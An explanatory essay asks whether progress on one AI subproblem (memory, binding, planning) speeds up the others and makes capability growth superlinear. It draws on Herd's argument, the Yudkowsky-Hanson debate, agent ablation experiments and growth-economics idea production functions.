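# Do advances on one AI subproblem speed up the others, and does that make capability progress superlinear?

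## What does the argument claim, and what would superlinear progress be?

Some forecasters make the mutual-reinforcement argument, which says that advances on one AI subproblem speed up progress on the others. Subproblems are parts of the work that different people can do separately, such as memory, planning, and binding (keeping track of which property belongs to which object). In their view, better memory improves planning, better planning makes memory more useful, and the whole system improves faster than a look at any one part would suggest. Forecasters who simply extend the present trend will expect powerful systems too late if this argument is right, while those who count on the compounding will expect them too early if it is wrong.

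### Herd's argument

Seth Herd, who had spent some twenty years studying how the brain makes decisions, set out a version of the argument in 2023. Programmers had just begun to wrap large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in scripts that gave them goals, stored notes and access to the web. Herd called such a system a language-model cognitive architecture. *Language model cognitive architecture*, an entry on the forum LessWrong that Herd last edited in 2024, describes the language model as the system's "cognitive engine", with other components added to make it pursue goals and to fill gaps in the model's abilities. AutoGPT, the best-known early example, split a user's goal into smaller goals and called the model repeatedly to work on each one and check whether it was finished.

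Herd compares a bare language model to a person with superb automatic command of language and very little else. It lacks executive function (the ability to direct one's own thinking) and episodic memory (the recall of particular past events). Each of these is more useful when the other is present. A system that can identify the hard part of a task can search its memory with a better cue, and a system that remembers more past attempts has more information for choosing a strategy. Herd wrote that improvements to each therefore "now improve the others", giving progress one more way to compound.

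Herd also expected fast progress because scripts around a language model cost little to write, so individuals and small firms could join in. This reason is easy to confuse with the first, but it depends on the number of people working and would hold even if no component helped any other.

Herd later put the claim more strongly when asked for the best case for very short timelines (forecasts that put human-level AI only a few years off). Herd argued that the gaps between current models and human cognition were smaller than they looked, and that modest work on neglected capacities would produce strengths that "build on each other nonlinearly". People can complete long tasks without near-perfect reliability at each step, Herd pointed out, because they check their work, correct mistakes and remember. A model that had a functioning memory for events and tended to check its own work might therefore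 become able to complete long tasks and direct its own learning at the same time.

Herd hedged these claims. In the sentence about nonlinear building, Herd also predicted unexpected roadblocks, and Herd called it an empirical question whether the new components would work and how quickly. In the 2023 essay, Herd warned that many things would work less well than hoped, that repeated calls to a large model take time and money, and that growth in the models alone might overtake the approach. Herd never estimated how strong the reinforcement is.

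One sceptical reader of the later answer objected that a system becomes harder to test and train as more of its components interact. The same reader noted that even a simple idea, having a model reason step by step, took about two years to get from a 2022 paper to o1, the OpenAI model that used it systematically. Herd agreed that more components probably do make a system harder to improve, but guessed that an agent able to direct its own learning could at some point make up for this. Interaction between components can therefore hinder progress as well as help it. For example, a change to the memory may break a planner that its designers had tuned to the old one.

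### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion.

1. Building a capable AI system divides into distinct subproblems.
2. Progress on one subproblem helps progress on the others.
3. This help outweighs the growing difficulty of each subproblem as the easy improvements run out.
4. No lagging subproblem holds the whole system back far enough to cancel the gain.
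5. Therefore total progress accelerates.

Premise 1 looks harmless, but the argument depends partly on it. A correlation between abilities cannot show whether they improve one another or share a common cause. If memory and planning both improve whenever somebody trains a larger model, they will rise together even though neither has helped the other. The economist Robin Hanson made a parallel point about people in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He accepted that human mental abilities correlate across very different tasks, and observed that this could equally be because the abilities complement one another or because they depend on some overall resource in brain chemistry.

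Most of what Herd wrote supports premise 2, largely by analogy with human cognition. For premise 3, Herd observed that plenty of easy improvements remained. That is a good reason to expect fast early progress but a weak reason to expect acceleration, since easy improvements become scarcer as people make them. On premise 4, Herd has since suggested that a system able to keep learning after its training could fill whatever gaps are left. This would help, but it relies mostly on one capacity, and it looks more like removing a single obstacle than like many parts improving each other.

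### Three meanings of "helps"

The word "helps" in premise 2 covers at least three different claims, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

**Complementarity** means that having one component raises the gain from adding another. Suppose a task requires a system to recall a fact and then plan with it, and the chance of success is the chance of recalling correctly multiplied by the chance of planning correctly. If the chance of planning correctly is 50%, improving recall from 50% to 60% raises the chance of success from 25% to 30%, a gain of five percentage points. If the chance of planning correctly is 90%, the same improvement in recall raises the chance of success from 45% to 54%, a gain of nine points.

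Nothing in this example makes the next improvement in recall easier to find. If a team needed a year to raise recall from 50% to 60%, it may need another year or two to reach 70%, however good the planner has become. At most, a better planner helps indirectly, by making better recall more valuable, which may persuade a company to spend more on it.

When components are complementary, performance can accelerate even if research on each one continues at the same pace. Suppose two components each start at one and improve by one unit a year, and performance is their product. Performance then runs 1, 4, 9, 16, so the yearly gains grow from 3 to 5 to 7 although neither component improves any faster. Proportional growth slows, from a factor of 4 in the first year to 2.25 in the second and about 1.8 in the third.

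**Research spillover** occurs when a finding on one subproblem makes the next finding on another easier or quicker to reach. For example, a training method devised for planning might save memory researchers a year of work. Premise 2 leads to compounding only if this kind of spillover occurs. Nearly all of Herd's examples instead concern complementarity, which is how well the parts of a finished system work together.

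**AI systems doing the research** is a separate effect, in which a finished system adds to the research effort by writing code or running experiments. Either this or research spillover can happen without the other, since AI systems could do research even if intelligence had no separate parts, and spillover could occur even if humans ran every experiment. A laboratory whose models write most of its code therefore learns something about automation, but very little about whether work on memory speeds up work on planning.

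### The earlier quarrel between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The idea is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued about a close relative of it with Hanson in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and again on a stage in New York in June 2011, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very suddenly.)

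Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, distinguished several ways progress can jump. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems", which is the same idea as research spillover. Yudkowsky's main example was calculus. In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back in as its input. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission set off. If that average is below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

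The threshold is the useful part of the comparison. Suppose each finding in AI leads, on average, to half of another finding. One discovery then yields 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discoveries. This doubles the return on the original work, but the chain of discoveries dies out. The argument therefore needs premise 3 as well as premise 2. Yudkowsky also noted that the comparison fails in places, because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and because great insights in human history have often led to others without ever quite forming a cycle.

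Hanson replied that innovation mostly does not come in large pieces. According to him, the research literature finds most of the value in many small innovations, while the rare ones of wide scope usually need many small ones to support them. The two had already been arguing about this for years. Yudkowsky's 1998 mailing-list message *Re: Singularity* includes Hanson's objection that half a dozen big insights would fit on a single page, and that anyone who read the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the core of general relativity fits in two sentences but takes years to understand.

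Yudkowsky and Hanson were still arguing two decades later. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed earlier Go programs after its makers had discarded all human knowledge of the game. Hanson (2018), in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, replied that one large advance should barely change an estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should barely change an estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning advances in unusually big lumps. Citations are spread across papers in much the same pattern in most fields, so unusually lumpy progress should produce an unusual pattern. Hanson expected machine learning's citations to follow the usual one.

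This debate was about how large the steps are and whether one team could use a large step to leave everyone else behind. Herd's argument requires neither large steps nor a single team pulling ahead, because many small improvements can speed one another up. Hanson's evidence would count against that only if the small improvements were also independent, and some of his own points suggest they are not. He describes broad innovations that depend on many small ones, and he cites with approval AI researcher Doug Lenat's view that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn.

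### Superlinear on which scale?

Progress is superlinear when it gains more each year than in the year before. Applying this definition to AI requires choosing which quantity to measure, and there are several candidates.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage a model gets right. It can't measure further progress once models score close to 100%. A capability index addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. Another measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. A gain of 3 means that the better method needs a third of the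 compute.

In this invented example, the index rises by ten points every year while the cumulative compute-equivalent gain triples. The last column gives the model's score on one benchmark of medium difficulty.

| Year | Capability index | Compute-equivalent gain | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 110 | 3 | 27% |
| 2 | 120 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 130 | 27 | 73% |
| 4 | 140 | 81 | 88% |

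All three columns describe the same models. The index gains 10 points each year, so its progress is linear. The compute-equivalent gain rises by 2, then 6, 18 and 54, which is superlinear. The benchmark score rises by 15, 23, 23 and 15 points, so it speeds up and then slows down. The index equals 100 + 10 × log₃(gain), so each tripling of the gain adds 10 points, and an S-shaped curve converts the index into the score.

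Real measurements behave in much the same way. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built the method behind Epoch AI's index from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They then compared capability with the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, measured in the time skilled humans need, that a model completes half the time. The logarithm of the time horizon followed capability closely. By their fitted formula, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies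 the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. The same progress is therefore roughly linear when measured as capability and roughly exponential when measured as time horizon.

Epoch AI treats its index as linear, meaning that a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not increase linearly with it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. The index's even spacing comes from the assumed S-curve, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. Time horizons have real units, but treating them as a measure of capability gives odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, so a single update would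 count as a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

The essay is right that "is AI accelerating?" can't be answered until someone picks a scale. But we can still ask a narrower question, which is whether progress will bend upwards on a scale where past progress runs in a straight line, such as the index or the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain. If the compute-equivalent gain triples every year, the line stays straight. If it instead rose threefold in one year, fourfold in the next and fivefold in the year after, the invented index above would gain 10 points, then 12.6, then 14.6. Steady exponential growth is already superlinear on many scales, so the argument goes beyond the familiar trend only if it predicts this kind of bend.

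We also have to account for inputs. A company that triples its staff and computers may make superlinear progress even if its subproblems don't reinforce one another, and progress may stay linear despite falling returns because budgets keep growing. For mutual reinforcement to be the cause of superlinear progress, the same effort has to produce faster progress over time.

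## How could progress on memory, binding or planning help the other two?

Herd's case for premise 2 rests mostly on human minds, but researchers can check part of it on machines. They build an agent (a language model that works through a task one action at a time), switch off its memory or its planner, and measure how much worse it does. These experiments can reveal complementarity but not research spillover, because the researchers don't record how long the next improvement took to find.

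Herd's own illustration is an agent that orders a hairbrush online. Suppose the customer wants a wooden one for less than $15.

### What the agent needs

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2024) borrows a scheme from psychology that separates **episodic memory** (past events) from semantic memory (general facts), procedural memory (how to do things) and working memory (whatever the agent is dealing with now). In a language-model agent, working memory is roughly the context window, the text the model can read at once. Past events are usually stored outside the model as short written notes. A program turns each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists. When something new happens, the program converts a description of it in the same way and pastes the old notes with the most similar lists into the context window.

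A well-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a village of 25 inhabitants, each run by a language model. The program ranked each inhabitant's notes by recency, importance and relevance. It also periodically showed the model the 100 latest notes, asked what questions they raised, and saved its answers to those questions as new notes called "reflections".

An agent buying a hairbrush for a customer may, if it has no episodic memory, go back to a shop that rejected the customer's card an hour earlier. It may also forget that it has placed the order, and place it again.

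**Binding** means attaching properties to the right objects. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses an example about fruit to explain why this is difficult. In a network where some units respond to colour and others to the kind of fruit, a red apple and a green pear activate the units for red, green, apple and pear. A green apple and a red pear activate the same units, so the network can't tell the two scenes apart. Greff and colleagues split the problem into three parts: dividing raw input into objects, keeping the descriptions of those objects separate, and combining the objects into new inferences and plans.

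Language models do bind, but not always reliably. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, traced how nine models do it. If the context lists 20 brushes with their prices and the question is what the nylon one costs, a model can use position, giving the seventh price because the nylon brush is seventh. It can also look for the price attached to "nylon", or follow a pointer, set earlier in its processing, straight to the answer. To tell these methods apart, the researchers copied internal activity from a run on one list into a run on another, choosing lists for which each method would give a different answer. Position determined the answer at either end of a 20-item list. In the middle, the position signal was blurred and explained only about 20% of one model's behaviour, and the other two methods had more influence.

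Models that also read images have more trouble with binding. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that such models tag objects by location, and traced binding errors to failures of these tags. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that the single vector a vision model uses to summarise a picture holds less than half of the information about which features go together.

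If an agent sees a wooden brush at $18 beside a plastic one at $9 and binding fails, it buys the wooden brush believing it costs $9.

**Planning** means choosing a series of actions by predicting what each will lead to. The characters in *Generative Agents* planned each day in five to eight blocks, then split the blocks into hours and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. An agent buying a hairbrush may, if it plans badly, pay before comparing prices or checking the delivery address.

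**Executive function** is the ability to control the other three by choosing what to attend to, what to recall, and when to give up on a plan. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, note that many older agent designs had one explicit step for committing to a plan and another for reconsidering it. ReAct, a widely used method for language-model agents, has no commitment step. An agent with weak executive function might search for "hairbrush" a sixth time after five failures. Herd saw AutoGPT get stuck in loops like this.

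### Binding and memory

Recall starts from a cue, which is useful only if it ties the problem to the right feature of the situation. In Herd's version of the task, the agent makes an extra call to the language model to identify the hard part. If that is the order form, it recalls orders from similar websites, and if it is finding the product, it recalls episodes in which a hairbrush was called something else. The cue "an order failed" would retrieve every failed order, so the agent needs a more specific cue, such as "the address form rejected the flat number", to retrieve the helpful one.

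Psychologists call the underlying principle encoding specificity. People recall an event more easily when their surroundings match those they stored with it. Wray and colleagues checked the simulated village against this principle. Its notes recorded objects but not the full context, its search relied on similarity of meaning, and the inhabitants could not deliberately compose a cue. A system that people often cite as having episodic memory therefore lacked the step that Herd's example depends on.

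In *RPMS*, Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026) built an agent that ties memories to circumstances in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating food and putting it away. Ordinary code, not a language model, tracks where the agent is, what it is holding, which containers are open and where it last saw each object. Each memory has a label recording whether the agent's hand was empty at the time, and the program discards memories whose label doesn't match the hand's current state. Switching off this check lowered the full system's success rate by 6.0 percentage points.

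Memory might help binding in return. Models lose track of items in the middle of long lists, so an agent that recalls three relevant notes gives its model less to mix up than one that rereads its entire history. Herd made a similar suggestion about keeping the context window clear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't study agents with a separate memory, so this is an inference.

### Binding and planning

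A plan can fail at its first step if it starts from a false picture of the world. To heat an object in ALFWorld, the agent must be at the microwave and holding that object. An agent that has lost track of what it is holding will attempt impossible actions, and the simulation returns only a message that nothing happens. The message gives the agent almost no information about its mistake, so its picture of the world gets worse and it attempts more impossible actions. Yuan and colleagues designed their system to break this cycle.

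The same loop can run the other way, with better tracking leading to fewer wasted actions and more informative replies, which make tracking easier. This is close to what Herd describes. But the loop lasts only for a single task of at most 50 steps, so it isn't evidence that research on one problem speeds up research on another.

Control over attention can also improve binding. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models mix up objects that share features, because looking for a green T also draws attention to red Ts and green Ls. People avoid this by attending to one object at a time. The researchers studied Molmo, a model trained to "point" by writing down each object's coordinates before counting the total. As Molmo pointed, its internal attention moved from object to object, although nobody had trained the attention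 directly. It also kept a record of what it had counted, so it did not restart the count from an earlier object when the researchers forced its attention back there.

The researchers then trained three other models to point. Binding errors disappeared in tasks such as counting and visual search, and the models performed better on arrangements unlike those in their training. Pointing solved a binding problem here by controlling attention and tracking where it had been. The result is also a rare hint of research spillover, because one team had introduced pointing in 2024 and psychologists had developed the theory of one-by-one attention decades earlier. We don't know how long a remedy would have taken without that earlier work.

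### Memory and planning

*Generative Agents* shows what happens when a model chooses each action without planning ahead. One character, Klaus, eats lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock, each a sensible time for lunch. With a plan, he eats once and then goes to the library. The plan helps because the program saves it in Klaus's memory and retrieves it later, so the planner would be of little use without the memory.

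Retrieval failures can also disrupt a plan. Another character, Tom, remembered that he meant to discuss the local election at a Valentine's Day party, but he didn't recall hearing about the party, so he was unsure whether there was one.

Planning helps memory by letting an agent choose what is worth storing. If an agent shopping for a hairbrush knows it will have to compare prices, it can save them and ignore the rest of each page. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) describes an agent that chooses "focus points" before it gathers experience, so that it collects more useful material. The agent succeeded in 91.00% of ALFWorld tasks with focus points and 88.06% without them. This small gain comes at least partly from collecting better memories.

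Many experiments don't measure this effect. Yuan and colleagues filled their agent's memory with 233 entries during a practice phase in which the agent already had written rules to guide it, then used the same entries when they tested memory without the rules. The village experiment likewise gave its weakened agents the memories that complete agents had gathered. Both designs measure how well an agent uses good memories, but not how much worse the memories would have been if a weaker planner had collected them. Both therefore probably understate how much memory depends on planning.

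### Strong memory with weak control

If memory and control reinforced each other automatically, models with excellent memory should also have good control. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families psychologists' tests of working memory, not memory for past events. The models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven.

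The models did much worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. In this test, the player must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by number, colour or shape, and notice when the rule changes without warning. People typically get 70–80% right, and every model scored well below that, even though some versions of the instructions spelled out a strategy. Models with better working memory were not reliably better at the card task. Two models trained to reason at length improved on a simple test of ignoring distractions but not on the card task.

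The models are small and old, and six are too few to establish much about correlations. Still, the result fits poorly with the expectation that one strong capacity will improve the others. These models could have all of the feedback available and still fail to use it to change their behaviour. The hairbrush agent has the same problem if it remembers five failed searches and runs a sixth.

### Removing one part at a time

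Researchers usually measure a component's contribution by ablation, which means removing it and seeing how far performance falls. *Generative Agents* reports an early and influential example. Its agents answered interview questions, such as what they would be doing at 10 the next morning, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. A rating system from competitive gaming turned the rankings into scores. The complete agent scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 without any of its stored memories. Human crowdworkers who wrote answers in character scored 22.95.

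Every part helped, but the experiment removed them in a fixed order. It never tested an agent that had reflections but no plans, so we can't tell whether plans make reflections more valuable. It also measured how believable the answers were, not success at a task.

Detecting an interaction between two components takes four scores:

interaction = both − memory only − planning only + neither

Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks with two components and 40% with only one of them, whichever it is. If it completes 20% with neither, the interaction is zero and the components' effects add up. If it completes 35% with neither, the interaction is +15 points, so each component makes the other more valuable. If it completes 5% with neither, the interaction is −15 points, so the components partly substitute for each other. An experiment that removes only one component at a time can't distinguish these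 cases because it never measures the score with neither.

Much of the research on agents uses this limited design. *M-Plan* (2026) reports that an agent solving formal planning problems did substantially worse when it couldn't retrieve past cases, and that each of its modules helped. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) removed retrieval, planning, reflection and the rules for communication between agents, one at a time. Without planning, agents that analysed biological data needed many more rounds of discussion and self-correction. Such results show that the components are useful alongside the others, but not that they strengthen one another.

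Some of the largest reported effects come from replacing a memory system. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), agents completed over 80% of tasks in MemoryArena, a test in which later sessions depend on earlier ones, but only about 45% when a long context window replaced their active memory. That would be a strong sign that long tasks need memory. The survey warrants some caution, though, because it is a second-hand source and misreports another result. It states that simulated villagers without reflection lapsed into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours, but the original study never ran a simulation without reflection.

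*Learning How to Remember* (2026) used a better design, testing two kinds of memory, summaries of successes and lessons from failures, separately and together. Each helped in ALFWorld, and the combination worked best. This doesn't show that they strengthen each other, because two useful parts will usually beat one even when their benefits only add up.

### Testing every combination

Yuan and colleagues measured all four scores for a memory of earlier tasks and a set of written rules. The rules listed which actions were possible and gave standard procedures for each kind of chore, so they did part of a planner's job. Using Llama 3.1 8B, the agent tried each of 134 new tasks once. It succeeded in 35.8% of them with neither component, 41.0% with memory, 50.7% with rules and 59.7% with both. Together the components added 23.9 points, compared with 20.1 for the sum of their separate gains, so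 the interaction was positive at 3.8 points.

This fits the simple model in which success requires two things to go right and their chances multiply. Memory multiplied the success rate by about 1.15 and the rules by 1.42. Multiplying the starting rate by both factors gives a predicted 58%, close to the actual 59.7%.

However, 3.8 points is only five tasks, and the standard error of the interaction is about 11 tasks if we treat the four runs as independent samples. The pattern looks even less clear in the breakdown by type of chore, converted here from percentages to numbers of tasks.

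| Type of chore | Tasks | Neither | Memory only | Rules only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at an object | 18 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 12 | +14 |
| Place an object | 24 | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | −8 |
| Clean | 31 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 17 | +1 |
| Cool | 21 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 10 | −5 |
| Heat | 23 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 15 | +4 |
| Place two objects | 17 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| All | 134 | 48 | 55 | 68 | 80 | +5 |

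The whole positive result comes from the "look" tasks, where memory and rules each hurt performance when used alone but not when combined. Across the other 116 tasks, the interaction was −9. Memory and rules were largely interchangeable for placing an object, since either one was enough for most of those tasks. A second test used GPT-4 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and found a positive interaction of 1.6 points on a 100-point scale.

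With more than two components, researchers often summarise the results with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the team could have been assembled:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of components, S is a set of components that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of components in S, v(S) is the agent's score with only those components, and the sum runs over every such set. In the household experiment, rules raised the score by 14.9 points when added first and 18.7 when added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 16.8. Memory's is 7.1. The two values add up to the full gain of 23.9, but they don't show the interaction between rules and memory because the method splits it equally between them.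 Complementarity can be seen in the scores used to compute the values.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, computed them for planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, testing all 16 combinations of on and off. A module is "off" when a weak model, Llama 3 8B, runs it and "on" when a stronger model does. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of improving a component, which is closer to Herd's question than the effect of removing one.

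On algebra problems, better plans evidently didn't help a model that couldn't carry them out. The agent solved 21.6% with weak modules throughout, and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet only for planning lowered this to 18.4%. Using Claude for the action module as well raised it to 63.2%, and adding reasoning raised it to 78.0%.

Their test of online shopping comes closest to the hairbrush task. The weak agent succeeded in 26.3% of cases, and the best agent that used a single stronger model for every module succeeded in 37.5%. An agent that combined modules from different models, chosen by their Shapley values, succeeded in 43.3%. In mathematics, the same method did worse than a single model. The mixture scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 86.6% when it ran every module.

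*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection. Apart from the tools, the components were mostly extra instructions to the model. On questions that require facts from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. On school mathematics, the combination of tools, reasoning and reflection solved 43% of problems, compared with 24% for all five components. Planning had a negative Shapley value on both tests, meaning that adding it to combinations of the other components lowered the score on average.

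Liu concludes that the effects mostly add up, because a formula with no interactions between components explained 91.6% of the variation in the document scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks because whether the agent had tools explains about 86% of the variation by itself, partly because agents without the tool component also lacked the standard way of submitting an answer. Some components did change from harmful to helpful depending on which others were present. Adding step-by-step reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.07, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised it by 0.09.

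Liu's tables also let us check directly for an interaction between memory and planning. Among agents with tools, the average interaction was +0.045 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.023 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Neither figure means much, because chance alone produces differences this large. The small model with tools and memory, for example, scored 0.180 in one run and averaged 0.227 over ten.

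The interference also faded as models improved. The best combination of components beat the complete set by 32% in the small Llama model, 19% in the large one, and almost nothing in Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu allowed only four reasoning steps per question, too few for memory and planning to contribute much, so the experiment is a poor test of the long tasks Herd has in mind.

### The cost of integration

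These experiments support the objection from Herd's critic that interacting components make a system harder to test and train. Five components have 32 combinations, ten have 1,024, and each new component doubles the number. Testers can't safely skip combinations when a component may help in one and hurt in another. The results also don't carry over well to slightly different versions. When Liu reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, tools alone still beat the complete set, but the ranking of the other combinations changed considerably.

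Components can also contradict each other. When Yuan and colleagues gave their agent both rules and memories, it completed 64 of the 134 tasks, fewer than the 68 it completed with rules alone. It reached 80 only after they added a procedure that deleted memories that conflicted with the rules and attached warnings to doubtful ones. This procedure changed the interaction between memory and rules from −11 tasks to +5.

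Herd accepts that existing agent projects seem to have run into this difficulty, but adds that no large and skilled team was known to have attempted the work. Herd's main answer is still that an agent that directs its own learning could go back and try a different approach, so its designers wouldn't have to repair every flaw by hand.

The household agent provides a small test of this idea. It wrote its own memories during practice, and 157 of the 233 entries were lessons from failures. The memories helped overall, but in tasks that involved cooling an object, the agent completed 13 of 21 with rules alone and only 10 with both rules and memories. The researchers attribute the drop to a conflict between the stored lessons and the simulation's rules. Learning from experience had created a new integration problem, which the agent couldn't correct because its memory was frozen before the test.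 To correct it, an agent would have to notice that a lesson no longer works and drop it, much the same skill that the models in de Langis and colleagues' card-sorting task lacked.

If agents start to repair and improve their own components, progress may well speed up, but that would be a case of AI systems doing the research.

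## How strong must the help be for progress to accelerate?

Experiments on agents don't test premise 3, that the help between subproblems outweighs the growing difficulty of each one. Growth economists have an equation that relates these two effects and gives a threshold the help must cross.

### One technology

An idea production function gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the level of technology already reached. The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses essentially this one:

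dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and L is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ is the stepping-on-toes parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises output by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

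Most of the argument about acceleration depends on the exponent φ, the standing-on-shoulders parameter. If φ is 0, past progress does not affect present research. If φ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A doubles what the same researchers achieve in a year, perhaps because they have better tools. If φ is −1, a doubling of A halves what they achieve, because they have already made the easy discoveries.

Suppose effort stays constant. The equation then has an exact solution, which Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, use to describe everything between stagnation and exponential growth:

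A(t) = A₀ × [1 + (1 − φ) g₀ t]^(1/(1 − φ))

Here A₀ is the starting level and g₀ is the initial growth rate. When φ is below 1, A eventually grows as t^(1/(1 − φ)). When φ is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. The table shows five technologies that all start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year.

| φ | Long-run pattern | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
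|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | t^0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4 times |
| 0 | linear | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | exponential | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | the same |
| 1.5 | explosive | 4.0 | infinite | – | 0.7 times |

Progress is superlinear on A's own scale if φ is above 0, because A then gains more each year than the year before. But A's growth rate still falls over time if φ is below 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, past findings make researchers more productive, yet each further 10% improvement takes longer than the last. The claims that ideas are getting harder to find and that researchers stand on the shoulders of giants can therefore both be true of the same field. Jones's rough estimates imply a φ of about −2 for the US economy as a whole and about 0.8 for the density of computer chips.

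If A is the compute-equivalent gain and effort is constant, a straight line on a logarithmic chart will bend upwards only if φ is above 1. Claiming that φ is above 1 is much stronger than claiming that past work helps.

The model must stop applying at some point before year 20, because nothing real becomes infinite. Groth and colleagues think a φ above 1 could describe only a passing phase. They also point out that steady exponential growth at constant effort requires φ to equal exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence. A field that grows exponentially for decades is more likely to have a φ below 1 and an expanding workforce.

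### Two or more subproblems

To represent mutual help, we can give each subproblem its own level and let the levels of the others affect its research:

dAᵢ/dt = θᵢ Lᵢ^λ × ∏ⱼ Aⱼ^(φᵢⱼ)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the subproblems are multiplied together. The exponent φᵢⱼ measures how much progress on subproblem j affects research into subproblem i. With memory and planning, there are four exponents. Two are for the effect of each subproblem on itself, and two are for research spillovers, the effect of each on the other. The equation does not include complementarity.

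Suppose that memory and planning have the same starting level, effort and exponents. Their levels then stay equal, so the two terms combine into A^(own effect + cross effect). The pair behaves like a single technology whose φ is the sum of the own and cross effects.

If the own effect is −1 and the cross effect is 0.5, doubling the level of memory halves the output of memory researchers, while doubling the level of planning raises it by 41%. These effects sum to −0.5, so each subproblem grows as t^0.67, compared with t^0.5 without the help. If both start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year, they reach 6.3 after a century, compared with 4.6 without the help. Even though each subproblem helps the other, progress is still slower than linear, and each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before.

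If the own effect is −0.5 and the cross effect is 1, they sum to 0.5 and growth is quadratic. Each subproblem on its own would have grown only as t^0.67, so in this case mutual help turns slowing progress into superlinear progress. Growth is still slower than exponential, and each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. For growth to be faster than exponential, the cross effect would have to exceed 1.5, which means that doubling the level of planning would make memory researchers more than 2.8 times as productive. Herd's examples make some help plausible, but they give little reason to expect that much.

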